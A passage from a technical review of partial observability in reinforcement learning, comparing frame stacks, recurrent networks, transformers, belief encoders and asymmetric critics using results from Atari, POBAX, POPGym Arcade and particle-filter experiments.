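(The paper's symbol for $\xi$ is $\gamma$.) $\mathbb O^\top b$ is the distribution of the next reading when the state has distribution $b$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ sums the absolute differences in probability. Different beliefs must therefore predict clearly different readings. The machine's sensor has $\xi = 0.4$, a perfect sensor has $\xi = 1$, and a sensor that ignores the state has $\xi = 0$.

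Under this condition, the expected difference between the true belief and one that starts from a uniform guess falls below $\epsilon$ after

$$t \ge C\,\xi^{-4}\log(S/\epsilon)$$

steps, where $C$ is a constant and $S$ is the number of states. A second version of the theorem replaces $\xi^{-4}$ with $\xi^{-2}$ but has an extra logarithmic factor. Neither version restricts the dynamics.

For example, if the machine never changes condition, its dynamics do no mixing and $\alpha$ is 1.4. But the readings still bring the two observers' beliefs closer together, because each "working" report multiplies the odds that the machine works by 7/3 and each "broken" report divides them by 7/3. After 14 "working" and 6 "broken" reports, the belief that started at 0.9 is above 0.999, and the one that started at 0.1 is at 0.990.

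The theorem shows how the required window grows, but it doesn't give a usable length. The proof guarantees only that each step shrinks a measure of the difference between the beliefs by an average factor of $1-\xi^4/2^{40}$. At that guaranteed rate, halving the measure with $\xi = 0.4$ would take about 30 trillion steps, whereas the beliefs in the table were nearly equal after six.

The theorem also doesn't apply when states are exactly aliased. If two states produce the same observation, being certain of one gives the same distribution over observations as being certain of the other, so $\xi = 0$. This happens in Pong when the observation is a single frame, which doesn't show the ball's direction. Decodability suits Pong better, since a few frames show the direction, but it excludes noisy sensors whose readings never determine the state with certainty. Golowich and colleagues leave open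 whether a condition on several observations at once could replace theirs.

For nearly aliased states, $\xi$ depends on probabilities, not on distances between images. A noiseless 1% difference in one pixel makes two states perfectly distinguishable by this measure, however steep it makes the value function. If noise hides the difference most of the time, $\xi$ is small and the required window is long. Halving $\xi$ makes the window 4 times longer in one version of the guarantee and 16 times longer in the other.

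### A cue that must last the whole episode

In the corridor where the light goes out without a trace, the colour never changes, so the dynamics do not make different initial beliefs about it converge.

If the agent can choose to leave for a reward of 0 when it has two moves left, it needs the last nine frames for its input to include the light when it makes that choice. With eight frames, its best expected value drops from 0.45 to 0, the same as with one frame. Adding 1,000 squares to the corridor before this choice raises the requirement to 1,009 frames.

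*Divide-and-Remember* (2026), which studies robot control, defines a task's memory length as the shortest window of history from which an expert's policy can be reproduced. A policy faces a memory problem if the window it receives is shorter than this.

The corridor requires a long window, but an agent that stores the colour at the start and keeps it needs only one bit of memory. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) constructs a task where a running count is optimal and windows with the same memory budget do strictly worse. With 10 bits, the agent can count from 0 to 1,023, but a window can hold only the last ten one-bit observations or the last five observation-action pairs.

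Recurrent networks update a summary in this way, and they may not need training to do so. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) reports that freezing a randomly initialised recurrent network caused modest performance losses in only a few tasks.

According to *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025), a general result by Yu and Bertsekas from 2008 shows that policies with a finite history can come arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy. The corridor is consistent with this result, because a window of 1,009 frames is still finite and the result doesn't limit how long the history has to be.

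### The price of a longer window

With two actions and two observations, each step of history can take four forms, so there are $4^4 = 256$ histories of length 4, about a million of length 10, and about a trillion of length 20.

In the machine example, each extra step cuts the bound on the loss by 30% and quadruples the number of windows. At $N = 22$, where the bound reaches 1% of the largest possible cost, there are 35 trillion windows. Each window is used to approximate the belief, which in this example is a single number, the probability that the machine works.

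Learning can get harder even faster than the number of windows grows. When the learning rate is one over the number of visits to an entry, Kara and Yüksel put the number of samples at the order of

$$\frac{(OA)^{N/(1-\gamma)}}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$$

At $\gamma = 0.8$, each extra step in the window multiplies this by $4^5 = 1{,}024$. The paper notes that other learning rates can do better.

The problem remains hard even when the model is known. For observable POMDPs, the planning algorithm of Golowich and colleagues takes time of order $H(OA)^{C\log(SH/\epsilon)/\xi^4}$. Because the exponent grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem, the algorithm is far faster than trying every full history, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. They prove that, under a standard conjecture about computation, no algorithm can do substantially better. *Learning in Observable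 POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) applies the same forgetting result to agents that have to learn the model.

### Will a network find the good policy?

A network doesn't need a separate entry for every window, but the guarantees above don't apply to it. Kara and Yüksel's theorem assumes a table, a fixed exploration policy, and infinitely many visits to every combination of window and action, none of which a deep Q-network has.

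The m-GOLF guarantee allows general function classes, but it makes two strong assumptions. The class must contain the optimal action-values, and a second class must contain whatever the Bellman equation produces from any candidate function. In the corridor with the faint trace, a class of functions limited to $L = 10$ fails the first assumption, even though every window reveals the state.

The algorithm also searches all the remaining candidates for the one with the highest predicted return. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single network in small steps, and may settle on a function that ignores most of the window. Efroni and colleagues prove how much data their search needs, but they don't prove that ordinary training would reach the same function.

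Theorists are still working on this gap. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) deals with finite sets of states, actions and observations. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) studies neural critics that receive a finite window. It calls the finite-time analysis of neural networks in POMDPs an open problem when the data come from the agent's own trajectories, as they do in PPO and similar methods.

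Gözel's main experiments, in which PPO agents gained almost nothing from a sufficient stack, show that the gap can matter in practice.

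## Do recurrent networks and belief estimates do better than frame stacks?

A frame stack can fail because it is too short, or because the network doesn't learn to use what it contains, as apparently happened in Gözel's PPO runs. A recurrent network avoids a fixed window by updating a summary of the past at every step. A belief estimate also summarises the past, but a designer chooses the update rule.

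### Learning what to remember

Write $m_t$ for the network's memory, a fixed-length list of numbers. At each step the network computes

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1})$$

and then works out action-values or action probabilities from $m_t$. (Some agents leave out the last action.) The belief update has the same form, but here training has to find $f$.

The network learns $f$ by backpropagation through time, which runs it over a sequence of consecutive steps and calculates how each weight affected later errors through the memory. A deep Q-network normally learns from single transitions drawn at random, so a recurrent version has to replay sequences of consecutive transitions instead.

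Hausknecht and Stone built a recurrent agent by replacing one layer of the deep Q-network with an LSTM and giving it a single frame per step. They tried two ways of replaying past episodes in training. One replayed whole episodes from the start and carried the LSTM's memory forward. The other started at random points in episodes, set the memory to zero and ran for a fixed number of steps. Both gave similar scores, and they used the second for their reported results.

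Starting each replayed sequence with a zeroed memory makes long-term memory hard to learn. Suppose each sequence has ten steps, but the light in the corridor went out 1,000 steps before the agent's choice. Every sequence that includes the choice then starts after the light has gone out, with an empty memory, so nothing in it predicts which choice will be rewarded.

One could instead store the agent's memory along with the frames and start from that. But the network's weights have changed since it was stored, so it differs from the memory the current network would have computed. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the R2D2 agent. They stored the memory and also replayed the first part of each sequence without learning from it, so that the current network could update the memory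 before learning began.

R2D2, an agent with an LSTM, exceeded human scores on 52 of 57 Atari games. When Kapturowski and colleagues removed the LSTM, the agent learned more slowly and reached lower scores. Recurrence helped this agent on Atari, but the ablation doesn't establish that the games hide relevant information, because an LSTM also changes the network's size and how it learns.

Not all of $f$ has to be learned. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* compares ordinary recurrent agents with agents whose recurrent units keep their random starting weights, while the layers around those units still train. One type of unit, the linear recurrent unit (LRU), updates its memory by

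$$m_t = \Lambda\, m_{t-1} + B\, o_t$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are all smaller than 1 in size. Its memory is a fading sum of everything it has received, even if $\Lambda$ and $B$ are random.

In a test where the agent sees one bit and has to report it after a delay, the trained LRU was always right at delays of up to 512 steps and the frozen one at up to 256. Across 18 partially observable tasks, the frozen LRU scored 0.464 and the trained one 0.458. Freezing did hurt a GRU, which kept 89% of its score. Much of what the agents learned in these tasks was therefore how to read a memory that the architecture already provided. This may not hold for tasks that need a more specific summary of the past, since the paper also cites earlier work in which frozen networks failed at counting.

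### Pong with half the screens missing

Hausknecht and Stone believed that four frames made their Atari games fully observable, so they used a harder test, Flickering Pong, in which each screen is blank with probability 0.5. They compared their recurrent agent, which received one frame at a time, with a deep Q-network that received the last ten frames. They backpropagated through ten steps when training the recurrent agent, so both agents had the same length of history to learn from.

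The recurrent agent won by 12.1 points on average and the stacked one lost by 9.9. Yet the stack rarely lacked the information. An agent needs two visible screens to work out the ball's velocity, and the chance that ten screens include fewer than two visible ones is

$$\frac{1+10}{2^{10}} \approx 1.1\%$$

With four screens it would be 31%. The ten-frame stack had therefore removed most of the aliasing, but the network apparently used it poorly. Finding the ball in a stack is a different problem for each pattern of blank screens. A recurrent network can apply the same rule at every step, updating its estimate if the screen is visible and carrying it forward if not.

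The advantage did not extend to other games.

| Game | Recurrent, ordinary | Stacked, ordinary | Recurrent, flickering | Stacked, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | not reported | not reported | 12.1 | −9.9 |
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 519 | 414 | 436 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 6,923 | 618 | 1,686 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,048 | 2,363 | 1,739 | 1,824 |

Hausknecht and Stone compared a recurrent agent with one that used a frame stack. On nine ordinary games, the difference was statistically significant only in Frostbite and Beam Rider, and each agent did better in one of them. With flicker, the recurrent agent did better in Pong, the frame-stacking agent did better in Beam Rider, and the other eight games showed no significant difference. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence is a workable alternative to stacking but has no systematic benefit. Giving the LSTM a stack of four frames at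 each step didn't help either.

Recurrence did make a difference when the flicker started only after training. The best agents from the nine ordinary games were tested with some of the screens blanked out. Both kinds of agent lost much of their score, but the recurrent ones kept a larger share at every level of flicker. This is direct evidence of brittleness to missing images, but not to altered ones. A blank screen leaves a gap in the frame stack that the network never encountered in training. A recurrent agent also receives the blank screen, but its memory still holds an estimate from earlier screens.

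The two designs also differ in speed. A training update took 77 milliseconds for the recurrent network over ten steps and 27 milliseconds for the ten-frame stack. Choosing an action took 2.5 milliseconds for the recurrent network and 9 milliseconds for the stack, because the recurrent network processes only the newest frame.

### Separating memory from other benefits

A recurrent agent can beat a memoryless one for reasons unrelated to hidden state. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the simulated Ant and Walker robots. Recurrent agents that could not see the robots' velocities did better than memoryless agents that saw both positions and velocities. If memory only recovered the missing velocities, the recurrent agents could at best have matched the memoryless ones.

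They therefore call a task memory-improvable only if an agent with more state information does better than one with less, other things being roughly equal. Memory could close the gap between the two. In their version of Battleship, for example, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. A fuller version shows a grid of all earlier hits and misses, which is everything a perfect memory could supply. A third version also shows the ships, which is information no memory could supply.

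Tao and colleagues' benchmark, POBAX, collects tasks with such a gap, including mazes, robots seen through a camera, and a survival game with the player's inventory cropped out. They tested three agents with memory: PPO with a recurrent network, the same agent with Allen and colleagues' penalty on the difference between value estimates from two λ settings, and PPO with a transformer.

A transformer keeps recent inputs instead of compressing them, and at each step it computes how much weight to give each one. It is in effect a long frame stack with a learned way of selecting from it. Like a frame stack, it can't use inputs that have left its window.

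Over 30 seeds, all three agents with memory beat the memoryless agent in every task but fell short of the agent with more information. Memory reduced the performance lost to aliasing but didn't eliminate it. The tasks were chosen because they had a gap between the memoryless and better-informed agents, so the result doesn't show how common such gaps are. The comparison didn't include a frame-stacked agent, so it's unclear whether a plain stack would have done as well on the easier tasks.

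Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, separate the effects further. Each of their ten Atari-style games comes in a fully observable and a partially observable version, with the same rules and image size. Let $J$ be the average return, with $\mathcal M$ for the full version and $\mathcal P$ for the partial one. They define two quantities:

$$\text{Gap} = J_{\text{memory}}(\mathcal M) - J_{\text{memory}}(\mathcal P)$$
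$$\text{Bias} = J_{\text{memory}}(\mathcal M) - J_{\text{no memory}}(\mathcal M)$$

The gap is what an agent with memory loses when part of the state is hidden. The bias is what the memory itself adds or costs when nothing is hidden. Rearranging gives

$$J_{\text{memory}}(\mathcal P) = J_{\text{no memory}}(\mathcal M) + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap}$$

so two agents can have the same score for different reasons. Two of the seven memory architectures they tested, Gated DeltaNet and MinGRU, scored 0.469 and 0.471 on the partial versions. The first had a gap 0.090 smaller, which suggests that it recovered the hidden state better, but its bias was 0.091 worse.

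The bias was negative for all seven architectures. Adding memory to a fully observable game made agents worse, even though a direct connection let the policy bypass the memory. In Battleship and Minesweeper, a larger memory tended to reduce the gap, while more recurrent layers tended to worsen the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that small memories alias histories, mapping different pasts to the same $m_t$, just as a short stack gives different states the same input. A learned summary therefore removes aliasing only to the extent that the network has learned to store the right information.

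Eight of the ten games need a memory that grows with the length of the episode, which rules out a fixed stack in principle. The other two, Breakout with a disappearing ball and Skittles with flickering obstacles to avoid, need only a constant number of frames. Wang and colleagues didn't test frame-stacking agents on any of the ten.

### Errors that stay in memory

A four-frame stack drops a corrupted frame after four steps, but a recurrent network may retain its effect for longer. In a single LRU memory cell with decay factor $\rho$, an input's effect shrinks to $\rho^k$ of its original size after $k$ steps, whether the input is a useful cue or a camera fault. A cell needs $\rho \approx 0.9965$ to keep half of a cue's effect after 200 steps, and it then retains errors equally long. LSTMs and GRUs have gates that can block an input, but they have to learn which inputs to block.

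Wang and colleagues measured how much trained agents depend on old inputs. They took the gradient of the final action-values with respect to each earlier observation and calculated each observation's share of the total:

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(m_n, a)\rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q(m_n, a)\rVert_1}$$

In a fully observable game, the latest observation contains everything relevant, so its share should be 1. But the first two-thirds of the episode had a substantial share for every game and architecture. They call this value smearing.

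The values can be right even when the gradient is non-zero. Past frames are correlated with the present one, so a network could combine them and be exactly right on the trajectories it trained on. But it could be wrong later if those correlations no longer hold.

To test this, Wang and colleagues recorded play by trained agents and either added noise to one past frame or shuffled the first few frames. Both changes altered the action-values, and sometimes the preferred action, long afterwards. Each shuffled frame was familiar on its own, so the image-processing layers couldn't have caused the problem. The changes affected both a transformer agent and an LRU agent, which fits the idea that any long memory can carry an error forward.

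These results do not necessarily contradict Hausknecht and Stone's finding that recurrent agents coped better with flicker, because the two comparisons are different. Wang and colleagues compare an agent with memory to the same agent without the disturbance, not to a stacked agent, so they show that the agent is sensitive to the disturbance but not that a stack would do better overall. A blank screen may also be easier to ignore than noise. Training matters too, since the LSTM policies that Zhang and colleagues trained against an adversary withstood false observations better than memoryless ones did.

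Recurrence also matters for smoothness because it lets small changes in earlier frames affect the value estimate. A recurrent agent may assign different values to two runs whose recent frames are identical and whose earlier frames are nearly identical. It should do so if a faint cue in an early frame determines the reward. Otherwise, memory has made its estimates sensitive to differences that can't affect a four-frame agent.

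### Giving the network a belief

An agent with a model of its environment can calculate a belief instead of learning a summary. When the state is continuous, a common method is the particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of weighted guesses called particles. At every step, the filter moves each particle according to the transition model, raises the weights of particles that fit the new observation and lowers the others. It occasionally replaces unlikely particles with copies of likely ones.

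An exact belief removes all harmful aliasing. It still averages over hidden states, but only over those consistent with the whole history, and no agent can do better than that.

A network still has to take the belief as input, and a set of particles has no natural order. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine ways of turning particles into a fixed-length input. The simplest used the mean and covariance of the particles. Others used small networks that process each particle separately and pool the results, or a Set Transformer, which also relates particles to each other. A tenth agent received only a frame stack. All agents used PPO with the same policy network design within each task and five seeds per setting.

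The table gives success rates when the encoder and policy learned together from reward alone. For Beacon Sweep it gives the fraction of beacons reached.

| Task | Frames in the stack | Frame stack | Mean and covariance | Best belief encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car–Flag | 160 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Ant Tag | 8 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Lantern Ant Tag | 8 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Hideout Ant Tag | 8 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
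| Odd–Even | 30 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Beacon Sweep | 60 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Faint Beacon | 60 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Diffuse Beacon | 60 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

In the Ant Tag tasks, a four-legged robot must catch a moving target that it can see only at close range. Episodes last up to 400 steps, but the stack no longer includes a target last seen nine steps ago. Gupta and colleagues did not test longer stacks on these tasks, and the near-zero scores could reflect missing information, difficulty in learning, or both.

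In the other tasks, the stack covered the entire episode, so it can't have been too short. In Car–Flag, the agent has to visit a place that reveals which end of a track gives the reward. Three of the five stacked agents solved every episode, and the other two always went to the same end. In Odd–Even, the agent guesses a hidden number from a series of noisy readings. An agent that picks the most probable number is right 88% of the time once it has enough readings, and one that repeats the latest reading is right 26% of the time. The stacked agent also scored 26%, so it apparently made no use of the other 29 readings.

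The clearest case is Beacon Sweep, where the agent has to reach five beacons that send out noisy position signals. A hand-written rule that uses only the newest frame and moves towards the nearest signal reached all five beacons in all 300 test episodes. The stacked network reached 24% of the beacons, and stacks of 20 and 60 frames gave the same result. Gupta and colleagues attribute this gap to the signals arriving in a different order at every step. An ordinary network has to learn to handle this, whereas a pooling network does so by design.

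The comparison gives the belief encoders an advantage, as Gupta and colleagues point out for the beacon tasks. In those tasks, the encoders receive the long-run distribution of signals from the first step, while the stack starts each episode empty. In Ant Tag, the filter also has the target's movement rule built in. It is fairer to say that a correct model plus a suitable encoder beats a stack without either. The experiment had no recurrent agent, so it can't separate the value of a belief from the value of any running summary.

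Belief inputs can bring aliasing back if the encoder discards too much information. In Hideout Ant Tag, the target is in one of two dens, and two other dens are deadly. Gupta and colleagues placed the dens so that the safe and deadly pairs could swap without changing the mean or covariance of the belief. An agent that receives only those numbers can't tell which pair is safe, and it succeeded in 29% of episodes. The stacked agent succeeded in 73%, but its frames included the locations of the active dens and their probabilities. It would do about as well by always searching the likelier den, which holds the target 74% of the time.

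An informative belief can also be hard to use. In Faint Beacon, the agent must go to the beacon with the fewest particles. Choosing randomly among the five beacons would be right 20% of the time, and no encoder that learned from reward alone did clearly better.

### Writing things down

Sometimes a designer can build the right memory without a probabilistic model. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) trained agents to break into simulated computer networks, as security testers do. The agent scans machines for their operating systems and services, and must exploit weaknesses to gain full control of two sensitive machines. Each episode has a new network of five to eight machines.

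An observation shows only the result of the last action, so the agent loses a machine's operating system from view as soon as it does something else. Simon and colleagues compared five PPO agents: one without memory, one with a stack of up to 32 frames, one with an LSTM, one with a transformer, and one that received the newest observation plus an aggregated record of earlier ones. The record is an element-by-element maximum:

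$$M_t = \max(M_{t-1},\, o_t)$$

If a scan finds that a machine runs a certain service, the matching entry in the agent's record becomes 1 and stays 1. The agent with this record learned up to four times as fast as the others. Each method was tuned with 250 trials, which makes it less likely that better settings explain the difference.

The maximum works because a machine's software doesn't change during an episode and the agent's access to it only grows. It would be useless for Pong, where it would leave a trail of every position the ball had been in without showing its direction. In this simulator, the maximum still leaves some aliasing, because a scan that finds nothing produces the same zero as no scan. Scans here are reliable, but if they could report software that isn't there, a false 1 would last until the episode ended.

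The result is evidence that a general-purpose memory is not always the best choice. An LSTM could in principle learn the same rule that the designer already knew, but it would have to learn it from rewards.

### Critics that see the state

Many agents train in simulators, where the full state is available. An actor-critic agent needs only its actor after training, so its critic can use information the actor will never have. This is called an asymmetric actor-critic.

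A critic that sees the state can stop bootstrapping from spreading the error at an aliased input to earlier inputs. In the A/B/X example, one-step learning gave A and B the same value because both led to the aliased input X. This critic gives the two states that appear as X their true values of 1 and 0, so it learns 0.9 for A and 0 for B even with λ = 0.

But *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) analyses a problem that arises when the critic receives only the state and the actor has memory. The agent's future actions depend on its past observations, which the environment's state doesn't include. The same state can therefore have different values depending on what the agent has observed, and a state-only critic averages over them.

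Suppose the corridor's light is in a side room, and the agent looks into the room in half of its runs. As before, walking on yields +0.9 if the light is green and −0.9 if it is red, while leaving yields 0. The agent walks on if it has looked and seen green, and leaves otherwise.

When the light is green, the agent earns 0.9 if it has looked and 0 if not, so the state-only critic learns a value of 0.45. When the light is red, the critic learns 0. Averaging over the two colours gives 0.225, whether or not the agent has looked.

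| What the agent did | True expected value at the choice | Critic with the state only | Critic with the state and the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Did not look | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |

An actor that learns from one-step targets with the state-only critic gets no credit for looking, because the critic gives a state the same value whatever the agent has observed. If looking carries a penalty of 0.05, the actor learns not to look, even though looking is worth 0.45. The critic distinguishes aliased states but undervalues gathering information.

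Baisero and Amato remove the bias by giving the critic both the history and the state. The critic's values, averaged over the states that are possible given a history, then equal the true value of that history. Setting λ to 1 also removes the bias from the actor's updates, because the target then consists of observed rewards and the critic only provides a baseline.

This explains why a state-only critic was harmless in Gözel's 2026 analysis, where it moved the resting gain back to the best memoryless one. The actor used only the current $v$, which is part of the state, so the state determined everything the agent would do. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) covers actors with memory by giving the critic both that memory and the state. For linear critics, this removes the terms caused by aliasing in the memory from the paper's error bound.

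None of this changes the actor's input. If that input aliases two states that need different actions, the actor can't tell them apart, and even a perfect critic can only help it learn the best compromise.

Hidden state can also help train the actor's own input layers. For some tasks, Gupta and colleagues first trained their encoders to predict a quantity available in the simulator but hidden from the agent, such as the direction of the right beacon. In Faint Beacon, this raised the Set Transformer's success rate from 12% to 88%, although the policy still received only the belief.

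In Lantern Ant Tag, where the label was the target's position, the same approach hurt performance. One pooling encoder's score fell from 59% to 30% when its weights were frozen after this training, and to 26% when they were trained further. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average position. If the target is equally likely to be on the left or the right, that average is in the middle, and training an encoder to output it does little to preserve the uncertainty the agent needs to recognise when it should search.
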